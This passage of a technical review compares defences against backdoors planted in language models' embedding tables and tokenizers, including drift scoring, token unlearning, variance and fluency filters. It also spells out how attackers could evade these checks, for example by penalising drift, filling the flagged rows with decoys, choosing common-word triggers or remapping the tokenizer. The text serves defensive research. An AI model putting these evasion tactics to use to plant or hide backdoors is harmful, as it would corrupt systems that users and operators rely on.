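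A more ordinary difficulty is that the defender may not know which version of a model the supplier started from. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether another clean checkpoint can take the original's place. For BERT they used a version trained on financial text, and for RoBERTa, a similar model, one trained on legal text. They didn't test E-PUR, but two methods that reset or mix weights throughout the model:

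| Model and method | Attack success rate with the original checkpoint | With the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Fine-mixing | 45.9% | 43.7% |
| BERT, Fine-purifying | 28.8% | 26.5% |
| RoBERTa, Fine-mixing | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| RoBERTa, Fine-purifying | 18.4% | 27.0% |

Fine-purifying uses Zhang, Chen and colleagues' indicator. They describe the performance as similar. That is fair for BERT, but in RoBERTa the substitute left noticeably more of the backdoor in place. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

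They attribute this to versions of a model differing mostly in directions unrelated to the ones that fine-tuning or the attack changes. This is only partly reassuring for E-PUR, because the length of a drift includes all directions. When two changes are at right angles, their squared lengths add. Suppose the wrong checkpoint adds 0.5 to every row in an unrelated direction. A rare trigger with a true drift of 1.3 then has a measured drift of √(1.3² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.39 and scores 0.46, while a harmless rare word with a true drift of 0.1 has a measured drift of 0.51 and scores 0.17. The trigger is still easy to find. If the checkpoint adds 2.0 instead, the scores are 0.80 and 0.67, and ordinary variation between words could hide the trigger. A checkpoint trained on similar text is therefore the better substitute, and a model trained from a different random starting point is useless because its rows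 are unrelated to the suspect model's.

A different training recipe matters less, because E-PUR only ranks rows within one model, and halving or doubling all the drifts leaves the ranking unchanged. A defender who used 0.1 as a universal cut-off would lose this advantage. Khilar found that two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate exceeded a detector's fixed threshold, and that none did after the weight changes were rescaled to a common size.

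### If the vocabulary has changed

The subtraction is valid only if row 2 belongs to the same token in both models. Suppose the supplier of the toy model adds a token at the top of the vocabulary, which pushes every other token down by one. Row 2 now holds the vector for "all", (0.0, 0.3, −0.2), while the trusted row 2 holds "deny", (0.9, −0.4, 0.1). The apparent drift is 1.18 even though nobody has changed either vector. If the defender reset the row to match the trusted copy, they would give "all" the vector for "deny".

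Matching rows by token text instead of row number fixes this problem. It also exposes a tokenizer that maps "deny" to the row for "allow", which a comparison by row number would miss. In that case, "deny" has the vector (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) in the suspect model and (0.9, −0.4, 0.1) in the trusted one, a difference of 0.91. The defender should then repair the tokenizer file, because overwriting the shared row would break "allow".

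New tokens have no row in the trusted copy, so they can't be scored. An attacker could use one as the trigger, and E-PUR would miss it. The defender can list the new tokens, which are usually few, and run the insertion test on each one. If a token looks suspicious, the defender can overwrite its row with the average of the trusted rows for the pieces it replaced, which is a milder step than restoring the old tokenizer. This removes the attacker's vector and gives the model a rough starting point for retraining.

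### If the trigger is common, or there are many

E-PUR tolerates more drift in common words. To score below 0.1, a word with a count of 20 must drift by less than 0.30, but a word with a count of 20,000 can drift by up to 0.99. This correction prevents false alarms for words like "movie", but it also helps an attacker who chooses a common word like "report" as the trigger. For a word with a count of 20,000, a drift of 2.0 would still stand out with a score of 0.20, but a drift of 0.9 would score 0.09, within the range of ordinary words.

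A common trigger also weakens the assumption that poisoned data contains the trigger far more often than expected. Suppose that a word already occurs in 2% of training texts and the attacker adds it to another 10%. It now appears in six times as many texts as before, while a rare string could go from no appearances to thousands. A defender could rank words only against others of similar frequency, comparing "report" with "movie" rather than "mn". Zhang, Lyu and colleagues didn't test common single words, but they did test the trigger sentence "I watched this 3d movie" and argue that E-PUR can help in such cases too.

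The limit of 200 rows is too low when there are many triggers. At half a second per added word, an attacker using EmbedX could plant 300 triggers in two and a half minutes, and resetting 200 rows would leave at least 100 active. The defender can instead look at the distribution of scores and reset every row above a visible gap, even if that means resetting more than 1,000 rows, which may slightly reduce accuracy.

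This may still not be enough. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, EmbedX also responds reliably to synonyms and translations that the attacker never linked to the vector. The attacker did not need to move those rows, so a ranking by drift would probably not select them. The defender would have to remove the response from the later layers instead.

### If the attacker limits the drift

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tried an adaptive attack of their own that heavily penalised the trigger's embedding row during training, so that E-PUR would be less likely to select it. Before any defence, the attack success rate was still 100% on both SST-2 and QNLI, a question-answering dataset. After E-PUR and Fine-mixing, the rate was 21.9% on SST-2 and 32.5% on QNLI, compared with 14.2% and 21.8% for an ordinary trigger word.

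These figures are weak evidence about E-PUR itself. The adaptive tests required higher clean accuracy (90% and 85%, instead of 89% and 80%), which tends to leave more of any backdoor in place. Any weakening of the backdoor may also have come entirely from Fine-mixing, since Zhang, Lyu and colleagues don't give the trigger's score or state whether it was among the top 200. They describe the penalty as weight decay, which normally pulls a row towards zero rather than towards its original values. If they used it in that sense, the row may still have moved far from those values.

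Khilar's experiments show the risk more clearly, although they concern a different statistic. When the attacker added the defender's statistic to the training objective as a penalty, the method, which had found a trigger token in both test designs, found it in neither. The attack still succeeded every time, and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. Drift in one embedding row is simpler than Khilar's statistic, so an attacker could probably suppress it at least as easily, and freezing the table during training prevents it entirely.

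If an attacker limits the drift so that the trigger's row stays close to its original, the backdoor must depend on later layers that have learned to respond to a nearly normal vector. Resetting the row would then achieve little, even if E-PUR selected it. An attacker who edits only rows can't change those layers, so they need a vector that stays close to the original and still works as a trigger. No one has published how small that distance can be in BERT.

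The attacker could instead leave the trigger's drift large and move several hundred unused rows even further, so that harmless decoys fill the 200 places. This would hardly affect the model's normal behaviour, but a defender who plots the scores would see hundreds of rare tokens far above the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning should not produce this pattern, so the defender could reset all of those rows.

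## Exposing trigger tokens by training only the embedding table

A defender who still has the training data can repeat part of the training and see which rows of the embedding table change, instead of estimating word counts as E-PUR does. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) bases a defence, BTU, on this idea. BTU needs the possibly poisoned data, a clean pre-trained model to start from and a small set of clean examples, but no list of triggers.

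BTU first briefly trains only the embedding table on the suspect data and flags the rows that change most. It then overwrites parts of those rows in a backdoored model trained on the same data. Brief fine-tuning on clean examples repairs some of the damage caused by overwriting.

### Why a trigger's row moves further

In poisoned data, the trigger predicts the target class almost perfectly, so every poisoned example moves the trigger's embedding row in the same direction. An ordinary word appears under both labels, so most of the updates to its row cancel out.

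Take a toy classifier that averages the token vectors of a review, multiplies the average by a frozen weight vector *w* of length 1, and turns the result into a probability *p* that the review is positive. If the review has *n* tokens and its label *y* is 1 for positive or 0 for negative, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves each token's row by

$$\Delta v = \frac{\eta\,(y - p)}{n}\,w$$

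At the start, *p* is about 0.5. With 10 tokens per review and a learning rate of 0.1, each positive review moves the row by 0.005 along *w*, and each negative review moves it back by the same amount. With invented counts, one pass through the data gives:

| Token | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Difference | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mn (the trigger) | 200 | 0 | 200 | 1.00 |
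| excellent | 54 | 6 | 48 | 0.24 |
| movie | 520 | 480 | 40 | 0.20 |

"Movie" occurs five times as often as "mn", but its embedding moves only a fifth as far. The example keeps *p* at 0.5. In real training, *p* approaches 1 on the poisoned reviews once the classifier has learned the trigger, so the updates to "mn" shrink and other words can catch up. This is a reason to train only briefly.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the triggers' embedding rows move because of the labels or the number of insertions. They inserted triggers into 5% or 10% of the training examples, and either switched those examples' labels to the target class or left them unchanged. The rows moved much further when the labels were switched, while the number of insertions made almost no difference.

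Freezing the other layers also makes trigger rows stand out more. If the whole model trains, the later layers can learn to respond to the trigger, so its embedding row may hardly move. With rare-word triggers in 10% of SST-2, the trigger rows moved almost 0.1 further than ordinary rows when only the table trained, but only about 0.01 further when the whole model trained. The defender runs this training, so an attacker who only supplies data can't freeze the table or penalise drift, as they could against E-PUR.

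### Three rounds of flagging

BTU runs the search three times. The first round keeps all the classifier's layers but trains only the embedding table. The second removes the transformer layers, so the table feeds directly into the final classification layer. The third repeats the second after removing from the training data the tokens that the second round flagged, which can make weaker triggers easier to detect. The suspect list combines the results of all three rounds, minus special tokens such as the opening marker.

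In tests on SST-2, the first round alone left an attack success rate of 17.2% for rare-word triggers and 29.9% for triggers based on sentence structure. The second round alone left 7.8% and 37.5%, plausibly because without attention each word has to influence the class by itself, which exposes single-word triggers but hides combinations of words. Jiang and colleagues say the third round is for complex triggers, but adding it to the second reduced the rate for sentence structure only from 37.5% to 35.0%.

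It isn't clear how many tokens BTU flags. The threshold α is 0.05 in the main experiments, and each round flags the "top α%" of the vocabulary. Taken literally, this means 0.05% of BERT's 30,522 tokens, or 15 per round. But Jiang and colleagues also define α as a number between 0 and 1, which suggests 5%, or 1,526 tokens per round. Three rounds could flag up to 45 tokens under the first reading or up to 4,578 under the second. A defender who wants to review the list by hand would need to know which reading is correct.

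### Replacing part of a row

The replacement values come from the padding token, a filler that software adds to short texts so that all inputs in a batch have the same length. Its vector carries almost no information about the text. BTU measures how much training changed each number in a flagged row. If the change is at least as large as the average change across the table, BTU replaces the number with the padding token's number in the same column. Otherwise it keeps the trained value.

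Here is how that works with rows of three numbers, a padding vector of (0.0, 0.1, 0.0) and an average movement of 0.3:

| Token | Before training | After training | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| mn | (0.1, 0.2, −0.1) | (0.9, −0.5, 0.8) | (0.0, 0.1, 0.0) |
| excellent | (0.6, −0.3, 0.2) | (0.7, −0.3, 0.9) | (0.7, −0.3, 0.0) |

The trigger becomes indistinguishable from padding, while "excellent" keeps two of its three numbers. Replacing the whole row would have erased both words.

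The threshold as printed is a problem because it compares the change in a single number with the average distance moved by a whole row. If all 768 numbers in a BERT row change equally, each changes by 1/√768, or about 1/28, of the row's total distance, so the row would have to move about 28 times as far as the average before BTU replaced anything. The changes may be concentrated in a few columns, or the experiments may have used an average per number. Implementers would need to check which of these is true before using the threshold.

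The measured benefit of working column by column is small. Jiang and colleagues compared BTU with three other ways of treating the flagged rows on SST-2, using an inserted sentence and a sentence structure as triggers:

| Treatment of flagged rows | Attack success, inserted sentence | Clean accuracy | Attack success, sentence structure | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.0% | 86.9% | 90.5% |
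| Add random noise | 13.8% | 88.9% | 26.0% | 90.0% |
| Restore the pre-trained values | 99.9% | 90.9% | 43.6% | 90.6% |
| Replace with padding values | 4.9% | 90.2% | 29.7% | 89.7% |
| BTU | 5.5% | 90.7% | 24.9% | 90.5% |

BTU's accuracy was 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the other padding method's. This isn't a clean comparison, because that method's description also mentions clipping the numbers that changed most.

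Restoring the original rows had no effect on the backdoor triggered by the inserted sentence, most likely because the later layers had learned to recognise the sentence from its original vectors. This backdoor doesn't meet the definition of a token-mapping backdoor. BTU still stopped it, because the model receives something close to padding in place of the trigger and can't recognise it. The effect is similar to deleting the trigger words from every input.

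The response in the later layers may therefore survive BTU, although the final fine-tuning could weaken it. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) makes the general point that a lower success rate for the original attack doesn't prove that a model has stopped depending on the trigger, because some of the effect can remain or shift to other triggers. Jiang and colleagues don't report tests with synonyms of the trigger words, or tests after further training that might move the overwritten rows back.

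### Four attacks and nine rivals

The main experiments used BERT-base on three datasets: SST-2, OLID (offensive posts) and AG News (headlines in four categories). Jiang and colleagues poisoned each dataset with four kinds of trigger. Two were inserted into the text, one a rare string such as "cf" and the other a phrase such as "I watched a 3D movie". The other two involved rewriting the whole text, either in a style such as the Bible's or with a fixed sentence structure that opens with a subordinate clause.

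They compared BTU with six defences designed for training (BKI, MF, CUBE, TG, ST and DPOE) and three designed to screen inputs at run time (ONION, RAP and STRIP), which they adapted for training.

| Dataset and trigger | Attack success, no defence | With BTU | Best rival | Clean accuracy, before → after BTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, rare words | 100% | 6.0% | 15.7% (CUBE) | 91.1% → 90.4% |
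| SST-2, phrase | 100% | 5.5% | 20.9% (TG) | 91.1% → 90.7% |
| SST-2, style | 54.7% | 6.8% | 17.4% (DPOE) | 90.4% → 90.4% |
| SST-2, structure | 90.5% | 24.4% | 28.2% (CUBE) | 90.7% → 90.6% |
| OLID, rare words | 100% | 4.0% | 10.5% (ONION) | 79.5% → 78.9% |
| OLID, phrase | 100% | 5.2% | 0.1% (RAP) | 79.7% → 79.1% |
| OLID, style | 52.3% | 5.3% | 25.7% (CUBE) | 76.0% → 79.3% |
| OLID, structure | 97.6% | 12.8% | 21.1% (CUBE) | 79.7% → 80.2% |
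| AG News, rare words | 100% | 0.8% | 1.6% (DPOE) | 94.5% → 94.4% |
| AG News, phrase | 100% | 1.6% | 1.9% (TG) | 94.5% → 94.3% |
| AG News, style | 73.7% | 11.5% | 2.5% (CUBE) | 93.4% → 93.9% |
| AG News, structure | 100% | 37.4% | 3.9% (CUBE) | 94.0% → 93.6% |

BTU had the lowest attack success rate in nine of the twelve tests and never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. For inserted triggers on SST-2, the attack success rate after BTU was about 6%, below the 9% that Yang and colleagues measured in a clean BERT, so probably little of the backdoor remains.

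RAP's win on OLID is misleading, because its clean accuracy fell from 79.7% to 62.1%. CUBE's two wins on AG News are real. When the trigger was a sentence structure, CUBE cut the attack success rate to 3.9%, compared with 37.4% for BTU, though its clean accuracy was 90.5%, about three points lower than BTU's. A defender who expects that kind of attack might well accept the lower accuracy.

BTU also worked when the attacker poisoned very little data. With the phrase in 0.7% of SST-2's training examples, the attack succeeded 92.4% of the time without a defence and 7.4% with BTU. Of the six other defences in this test, MF reduced the rate to 38.3% and the rest left it at 89% or more.

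In another test, the attacker trained the model to ignore incomplete versions of a long trigger, so that only the full sequence worked. BTU reduced the attack's success rate to 7.2%, presumably because losing a few words was enough to break the sequence. Jiang and colleagues call both tests adaptive attacks, but the attacker did not choose the poisoned text in either test specifically to keep the trigger rows from moving.

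### Sentence structure

A trigger based on sentence structure has no fixed trigger word, but BTU still reduces its success because the rewritten sentences tend to share punctuation and conjunctions such as "when" and "if". These tokens also appear in ordinary sentences under every label, so their embedding rows move less. The plotted distances are on a scale of about 0.01 for sentence structure and 0.1 for inserted phrases.

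Even if BTU flags "when" and "if", the model can still detect the sentence structure from the order of the remaining words. *BadLLM-TG* (2026), which uses a language model to generate likely triggers, also did worst against sentence-structure triggers. It left an attack success rate of 29.1%, compared with 7.8% to 18.5% for the other three types.

### Honest words that predict a label

A trigger and an ordinary word with equally consistent labels look the same in the toy arithmetic. If "excellent" appeared in 225 positive reviews and 25 negative ones, the difference would be 200, the same as for "mn", and its row would move just as far. BTU also flags a fixed share of the vocabulary in every round, so when the trigger consists of three rare strings, almost all the other flagged words are harmless.

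Changing the threshold shows what these false alarms cost. The figures are again for SST-2, with 10% of the training data poisoned:

| α | Attack success, phrase | Clean accuracy | Attack success, structure | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 5.9% | 91.1% | 37.9% | 90.6% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 91.0% | 24.8% | 90.2% |
| 0.10 | 4.9% | 87.6% | 16.0% | 89.7% |

Raising α from 0.05 to 0.10 did not improve the defense against the phrase trigger, and it lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Against the sentence-structure trigger, the same change stopped about a third of the remaining attacks and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. The best α therefore depends on the type of trigger, which the defender doesn't know.

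BTU could also do concentrated damage that barely changes average accuracy. In a dataset of offensive posts, slurs probably predict the "offensive" label better than any other words, so BTU is likely to flag them. A classifier that partly loses them might miss some of the worst posts. Jiang and colleagues don't list the flagged words or report a false alarm rate, so it is hard to tell whether this happened on OLID.

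A defender with the training data can look up the examples that contain each flagged word and check whether the labels are right. For example, "mn" in a scathing review labelled positive is cause for concern, while "excellent" in a glowing review labelled positive is not. This check doesn't work against clean-label attacks, where every label is correct.

### Triggers made of common words

Clean data limits how well a single common word can serve as a trigger. If an attacker wants "movie" to make the classifier label every review positive, training on the 480 clean negative reviews that contain the word counteracts the change to its embedding row, and the effect grows as the classifier starts to get those reviews wrong. The attacker would need enough poisoned examples to outweigh the clean ones.

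A combination of common words avoids this conflict because each word can keep its normal meaning when it appears alone. BTU did well against "I watched a 3D movie", but "3D" is unusual enough in film reviews to expose the phrase. A pair such as "watched" and "evening" would be a harder test, because neither word predicts the label on its own and only the first round includes the attention layers that could link them. If BTU flagged such words, overwriting them would affect many more clean inputs than overwriting "cf".

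### Other models and later tests

With 10% of SST-2 poisoned, attacks using an inserted phrase still succeeded after BTU 19.7% of the time in RoBERTa, 25.8% in GPT-2 and 5.2% in LLaMA2-7B. Attacks using sentence structure succeeded 23.6%, 30.0% and 22.1% of the time. Jiang and colleagues say it is still an open question whether BTU works for "more advanced large language models". LLaMA2-7B was the largest model they tried, and they used it only to classify reviews. A model that writes free text has no single target label, so the argument about consistent gradients would need to hold for whole sequences of output tokens.

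No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments on poisoned training data. *Patronus* compares BTU with other defenses on nine classification tasks, but its backdoors were planted in BERT before the victim fine-tuned it. With BTU applied, the POR-2 attack still had a success rate of about 50% or more on eight of the nine tasks, including 83% on SST-2. The results for the other two attacks, NeuBA and POR-1, are less reliable because the table lists the same success rates for both on five tasks, which looks like a copying error.

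One would expect this poor result if BTU ran on the victim's own clean data. The triggers don't occur in that data, so training would not change their embedding rows and the search would not find them.

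## Checking vectors while a prompt is processed

E-PUR and BTU both clean a model before anyone uses it. A defender who runs the model can also check vectors while it processes a prompt. An attacker can use a backdoor only by getting the trigger into a prompt, and the trigger's corrupted vector must then pass from the embedding table to the first layer. The defender can inspect the vectors at that point and remove suspicious ones. Yan and colleagues tested such a filter against EmbedX, their own attack, which gives several trigger words nearly the same trained vector.

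### The variance filter

The filter takes the vector of each token in the prompt and computes the variance of the numbers in it. For a vector *v* of *d* numbers with mean *v̄*, this is

$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(v_j - \bar{v})^2$$

It then drops any token whose variance is far from the normal level, so the first layer receives only the remaining tokens.

In the toy table, the row for "deny" is (0.9, −0.4, 0.1). Its mean is 0.2, the three numbers differ from the mean by 0.7, −0.6 and −0.1, and the variance is (0.49 + 0.36 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.29. The other four words have variances between 0.04 and 0.20. If an attacker overwrites the row for "deny" with (2.1, −1.5, 0.6), its variance rises to 2.18, and a filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would drop the word.

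Without the filter, EmbedX succeeded every time on all five datasets. With it, the attack still worked on most triggered prompts:

| Dataset | Attack success with the filter | Change (points) | Clean accuracy with the filter | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 76% | −24 | 95.0% | −3.0 |
| IMDB (longer film reviews) | 74% | −26 | 94.0% | −1.6 |
| Twitter (hate speech) | 86% | −14 | 88.0% | −1.2 |
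| Emotion (six emotions) | 72% | −28 | 90.0% | −0.4 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 82% | −18 | 43.6% | −0.5 |

The accuracy for Alpaca comes from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

Yan and colleagues don't define the normal level, report how many harmless tokens the filter dropped, or name the model. Adding the lost accuracy back gives 98.0% for SST-2 and 95.6% for IMDB. In their main results, the first figure matches only Gemma2-9B and the second only LLaMA3-8B. The rows may therefore come from different models, in which case the differences between them are weak evidence about the datasets.

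### What variance misses

Variance ignores the order of the numbers in a vector, so replacing (0.9, −0.4, 0.1) with (0.1, 0.9, −0.4) leaves it unchanged, just as it leaves the length unchanged. The two measures are closely related:

$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \frac{\lVert v \rVert_2^2}{d} - \bar{v}^2$$

If the numbers in a row average close to zero, their variance is almost exactly the row's squared length divided by *d*. Yang and colleagues' edited row kept its original length, so their attack would probably pass this filter too. A tampered tokenizer that sends "deny" to the row for "allow" would probably also pass, because that row is ordinary.

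EmbedX avoids the filter by penalizing distance, which reduced the gap between the soft trigger and ordinary tokens from 0.57–0.72 to 0.10–0.15. Two vectors of *d* numbers that are a distance *D* apart can differ in standard deviation, the square root of the variance, by at most *D*/√*d*. When *d* is 4,096, this limit falls from about 0.011 to about 0.002. The ordinary spread of values was about 0.02 in the reasoning models that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attacked. A difference of 0.011 might stand out against that spread, but one of 0.002 would probably be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between words.

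This calculation assumes the published figures are plain Euclidean distances, as the paper's method section defines them. On any scale, the penalty reduces the difference available to the filter to roughly a fifth of its original size. Yan and colleagues didn't run the filter against the unconstrained vector, so we don't know how much of EmbedX's resistance comes from the penalty.

### One scan of the table does the same job

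An embedding table returns the same row for a token every time, so if the filter uses a fixed threshold, its result for "mn" is the same in every prompt. The defender can therefore check all the tokens in advance by computing the variance of each row once, which is a small calculation even with a vocabulary of 130,000. This adds no delay when the model is running, and it produces a list of suspect tokens to examine, compare with a trusted copy or reset.

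The results in the table suggest that Yan and colleagues did not use a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold would catch a one-token trigger in every prompt or in none, but the attack success rates fell only partway. These rates may be averages over several trigger words, some of which the filter always caught, or the filter may have compared each token with the others in the same prompt.

Suppose the filter drops any token whose variance is more than twice the average for its prompt. In "deny all users", the average is 0.13, and the filter drops "deny". In "deny all unauthorized users", the average is 0.15, and the filter keeps "deny", even though its vector is the same. Adding "unauthorized" changes the result but gives no further evidence about whether someone tampered with the row for "deny".

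A live check is worth having when the surrounding words help to identify a trigger, as they can when a nonsense string appears in the middle of a normal sentence. It is also worth having when the vector that reaches the first layer differs from the one in the embedding table.

### Vectors altered after the lookup

*Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that code distributed with a model can change the embedding layer's output while the model runs, without altering the stored weights or the prompt. A scan of the stored embedding table would therefore not detect the attack.

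The matching check is to compare the layer's output with the stored row. For a token with ID *i*, the defender computes

$$\lVert v_{\text{out}} - E_i \rVert_2$$

where *v*<sub>out</sub> is the vector that leaves the embedding layer and *Eᵢ* is the token's row in the file. The result should be zero, apart from rounding and any fixed scaling that the model's published design includes. In BERT, the comparison has to come before the model adds the position and segment vectors, which legitimately change the numbers.

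Suppose the stored row for "deny" is (0.9, −0.4, 0.1) but the layer returns (0.9, −0.4, 0.4). The difference is 0.3, so the check raises an alarm. The variance filter would miss this change because both vectors have a variance of 0.29.

The check takes one subtraction per number, which is negligible compared with the computation in the transformer layers. The defender should read the stored rows with separate software, since code that can change the vectors might also interfere with a check in the same program. The check also requires a clean stored table. If an attacker has overwritten the row for "deny", the layer returns the overwritten row, so the difference is zero and the check misses the change.

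Yuan and colleagues suggest a related repair but didn't test it. It replaces each altered vector with the most similar vocabulary row. A defender who already has the token's ID can restore the stored row without this search. Yuan and colleagues also recommend checking file hashes and looking for code that intercepts the layer's output. Loading the weights with a trusted library, without running any of the supplier's code, should remove the source of the problem.

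### Deleting words that don't fit

Fluency filters look at the text of the prompt instead of its vectors. The best known is ONION, which uses GPT-2, an older language model, to find words that don't fit their sentence. GPT-2 gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity turns these probabilities into a single number, which is lower when the text is more predictable. As *MSDT* (2022) explains, ONION scores the word at position *i* as

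$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

where *p*₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and *pᵢ* is its perplexity without that word. A high score means that the sentence reads more naturally without the word. ONION deletes words that score above a threshold, which the defender sets between −100 and 0.

Take the review "the plot was mn dull", with invented perplexities and a total of 900 for the full sentence:

| Word removed | Perplexity without it | Score |
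|---|---|---|
| mn | 150 | 750 |
| dull | 860 | 40 |
| plot | 950 | −50 |

With a threshold of zero, the filter removes "mn" and also "dull", the only word a classifier could use to identify the reviewer's opinion. A threshold of −100 would also remove "plot".

Deleting a trigger works no matter how the attacker built the backdoor, because the model never looks up the trigger's row. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMBERT*, tested ONION on SST-2 against Kurita and colleagues' attack, which replaces embedding rows and retrains the model. ONION reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 57.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. When the trigger was the sentence "I watched this movie", the attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time. Each word in that sentence fits the words around it, so removing any one of them does little to improve fluency.

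ONION also needs clean validation data to choose its threshold. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) introduced a simpler version that deletes a word whenever its removal lowers the perplexity, equivalent to a threshold of zero. On film reviews, this cut a backdoor's success rate by 20.2 percentage points to 79.7%, and clean accuracy by 2.5 points. On hate speech, it cut the success rate by 11.7 points to 87.9%, and clean accuracy by 5.0 points.

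Yan and colleagues used the simpler version against EmbedX:

| Dataset | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| IMDB | 50.3% | 20.6% |
| Twitter | 69.3% | 11.2% |
| Emotion | 73.7% | 19.4% |
| Alpaca | 18.2% | 11.5% |

The type of trigger explains much of the variation. The Emotion triggers were odd or rare words such as "t3st", "facbok" and "quixotic", while the Alpaca triggers were common words such as "report" and "balance", which fit easily into normal sentences. The filter also considerably reduced the clean accuracy of some classifiers, with a drop of around 25 percentage points in the test with "quixotic".

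The false alarm rates understate how often the filter changes harmless prompts. Yan and colleagues counted a false alarm only if the filter deleted more than three words from a prompt with no trigger. Deleting a word that matters to the prompt's meaning, such as "dull" or "not", didn't count by itself.

Fluency filters are also slow. ONION computes a perplexity score for the full prompt and another for each version with one word removed, so a 1,000-word prompt requires 1,001 scores.

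More recent tests are no more encouraging. In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) used AUROC to measure how well ONION separates triggered prompts from clean ones. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered prompt looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. ONION scored 0.794 for a rare-word trigger and 0.653 for a trigger in the instructions. It scored 0.502 for a trigger that depended on context, such as a date, and 0.226 for one based on sentence structure, where the triggered prompts usually looked less suspicious than the clean ones.

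Measuring the perplexity of the whole prompt did better on all four attacks, with scores from 0.788 to 0.976. Deleting words one by one may therefore be a poor way to decide whether a prompt is suspicious, even if it helps to locate an odd word. None of the four attacks specifically edited embedding rows, but a fluency filter uses only the text, so an edited row would not change its score.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

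Even the best detection rate in Yan and colleagues' tests is hard to use, because almost all prompts are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 10 contain a trigger. At the Emotion dataset's rates of 73.7% and 19.4%, the filter gives the following results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered prompts | about 7 | about 3 | 10 |
| Harmless prompts | about 1,938 | about 8,052 | 9,990 |

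About one flag in 264 is correct. Someone who reviewed every flag by hand would read nearly 2,000 prompts to find seven triggers, and would still miss three. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07% for there to be as many true flags as false ones.

Better detectors have the same problem. Wen and colleagues propose a detector that monitors the model's output instead of its input. It uses speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a small model propose tokens that the main model accepts or rejects. A clean small model doesn't predict the attacker's response, so the main model rejects more of its proposals when a backdoor is active. With the threshold set to catch 95% of triggered prompts, the detector wrongly flagged 3.3% to 9.7% of clean ones. In the example above, it would catch nine or ten triggers and raise 330 to 969 false alarms.

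These calculations assume that triggers are rare and that the defender treats each flag separately. A token that appears in many flagged prompts from different users deserves more attention than one that appears once. The defender can then test that token's row in the embedding table directly, and one correct finding there protects every later prompt.

Yan and colleagues published no false alarm rate for the variance filter, so the same calculation can't be done for it. Its small effect on clean accuracy suggests that it either dropped few harmless tokens or dropped ones that didn't matter much.

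### Dropping, substituting or refusing

Once a filter has flagged a token, the simplest response is to drop it, as Yan and colleagues did. This keeps the corrupted vector out of the network but can change the meaning of the prompt. If "Deny" is dropped from "Deny all unauthorized users", the model receives only "all unauthorized users", with no indication that a word is missing.

Substituting a neutral vector, such as the one for padding, removes the trigger but keeps the other words in their places. In principle this should do less damage. The closest published comparison is by He and colleagues, who flagged the three tokens with the most influence on a BERT classifier's prediction and then either deleted them or masked them so that they couldn't contribute to it. On SST-2, the two treatments gave almost the same results:

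| Trigger | Treatment | Attack success | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | Delete | 36.7% | 16.6 |
| Rare words | Mask | 36.0% | 15.3 |
| Inserted sentence | Delete | 14.0% | 16.5 |
| Inserted sentence | Mask | 13.7% | 15.8 |

Accuracy fell so far because the most influential words in a clean review are usually the ones that reveal its sentiment, such as "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film". When He and colleagues deleted tokens only from inputs that a second test also flagged as suspicious, the accuracy loss for the rare-word attack shrank to 1.0 point, but the attack success rate rose to 60.4%. When they instead gave the filter the exact number of trigger tokens in each input, attack success fell to 12.2% and accuracy was 92.4%, about the same as without a defence. For a classifier, then, choosing the right tokens matters far more than whether the defender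 deletes or masks them.

A third kind of substitution changes the spelling. The method in *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) first checks whether the sentence as a whole looks suspicious. Only if it does, the method inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious tokens. This should work against a token-mapping backdoor because the misspelled word gets different token IDs, so the model no longer looks up the corrupted row. If the filter changes a harmless word by mistake, the model may still recognise it, which would be impossible if the word had been deleted.

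If a trusted copy of the model is available, the best substitute is that copy's vector for the same token, because it removes the attacker's change and keeps the word's meaning. But a defender with a trusted copy can make the same replacement in the embedding table before deploying the model, so there is little reason to wait for a prompt.

Refusing the whole prompt avoids answering a damaged version of it. For a model that controls access to a system, this is safer than acting on an instruction with a missing word. But the service also turns away an honest user with every false alarm. At the rates in the example, it would refuse 1,938 of 9,990 harmless prompts, and the three triggers that the filter missed would still work.

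Wen and colleagues suggest sending only suspicious prompts to a safer fallback, such as the original, clean model. That model might be less accurate at the specialised task, but it should not respond to the trigger. After a false alarm, the user then gets a somewhat worse or slower answer instead of none. If the fallback can handle the extra traffic, a defender can therefore set a lower threshold than would be tolerable if every flagged prompt were refused, and so catch more triggers.

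## Checking the tokenizer and the vocabulary

A tokenizer file can give "deny" the ID of "allow" without changing the embedding table. Drift scoring and the variance filter both examine vectors, so they are unlikely to detect this, and the defender has to check the tokenizer separately.

Tampering can affect text on its way into the model or on its way out, and NVIDIA calls these encoding and decoding attacks. In an encoding attack, the user's words get the wrong IDs, so the model receives the wrong input. In a decoding attack, the model outputs the right IDs, but the tokenizer turns them into the wrong text for the user or a connected tool.

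### Changing what the model reads

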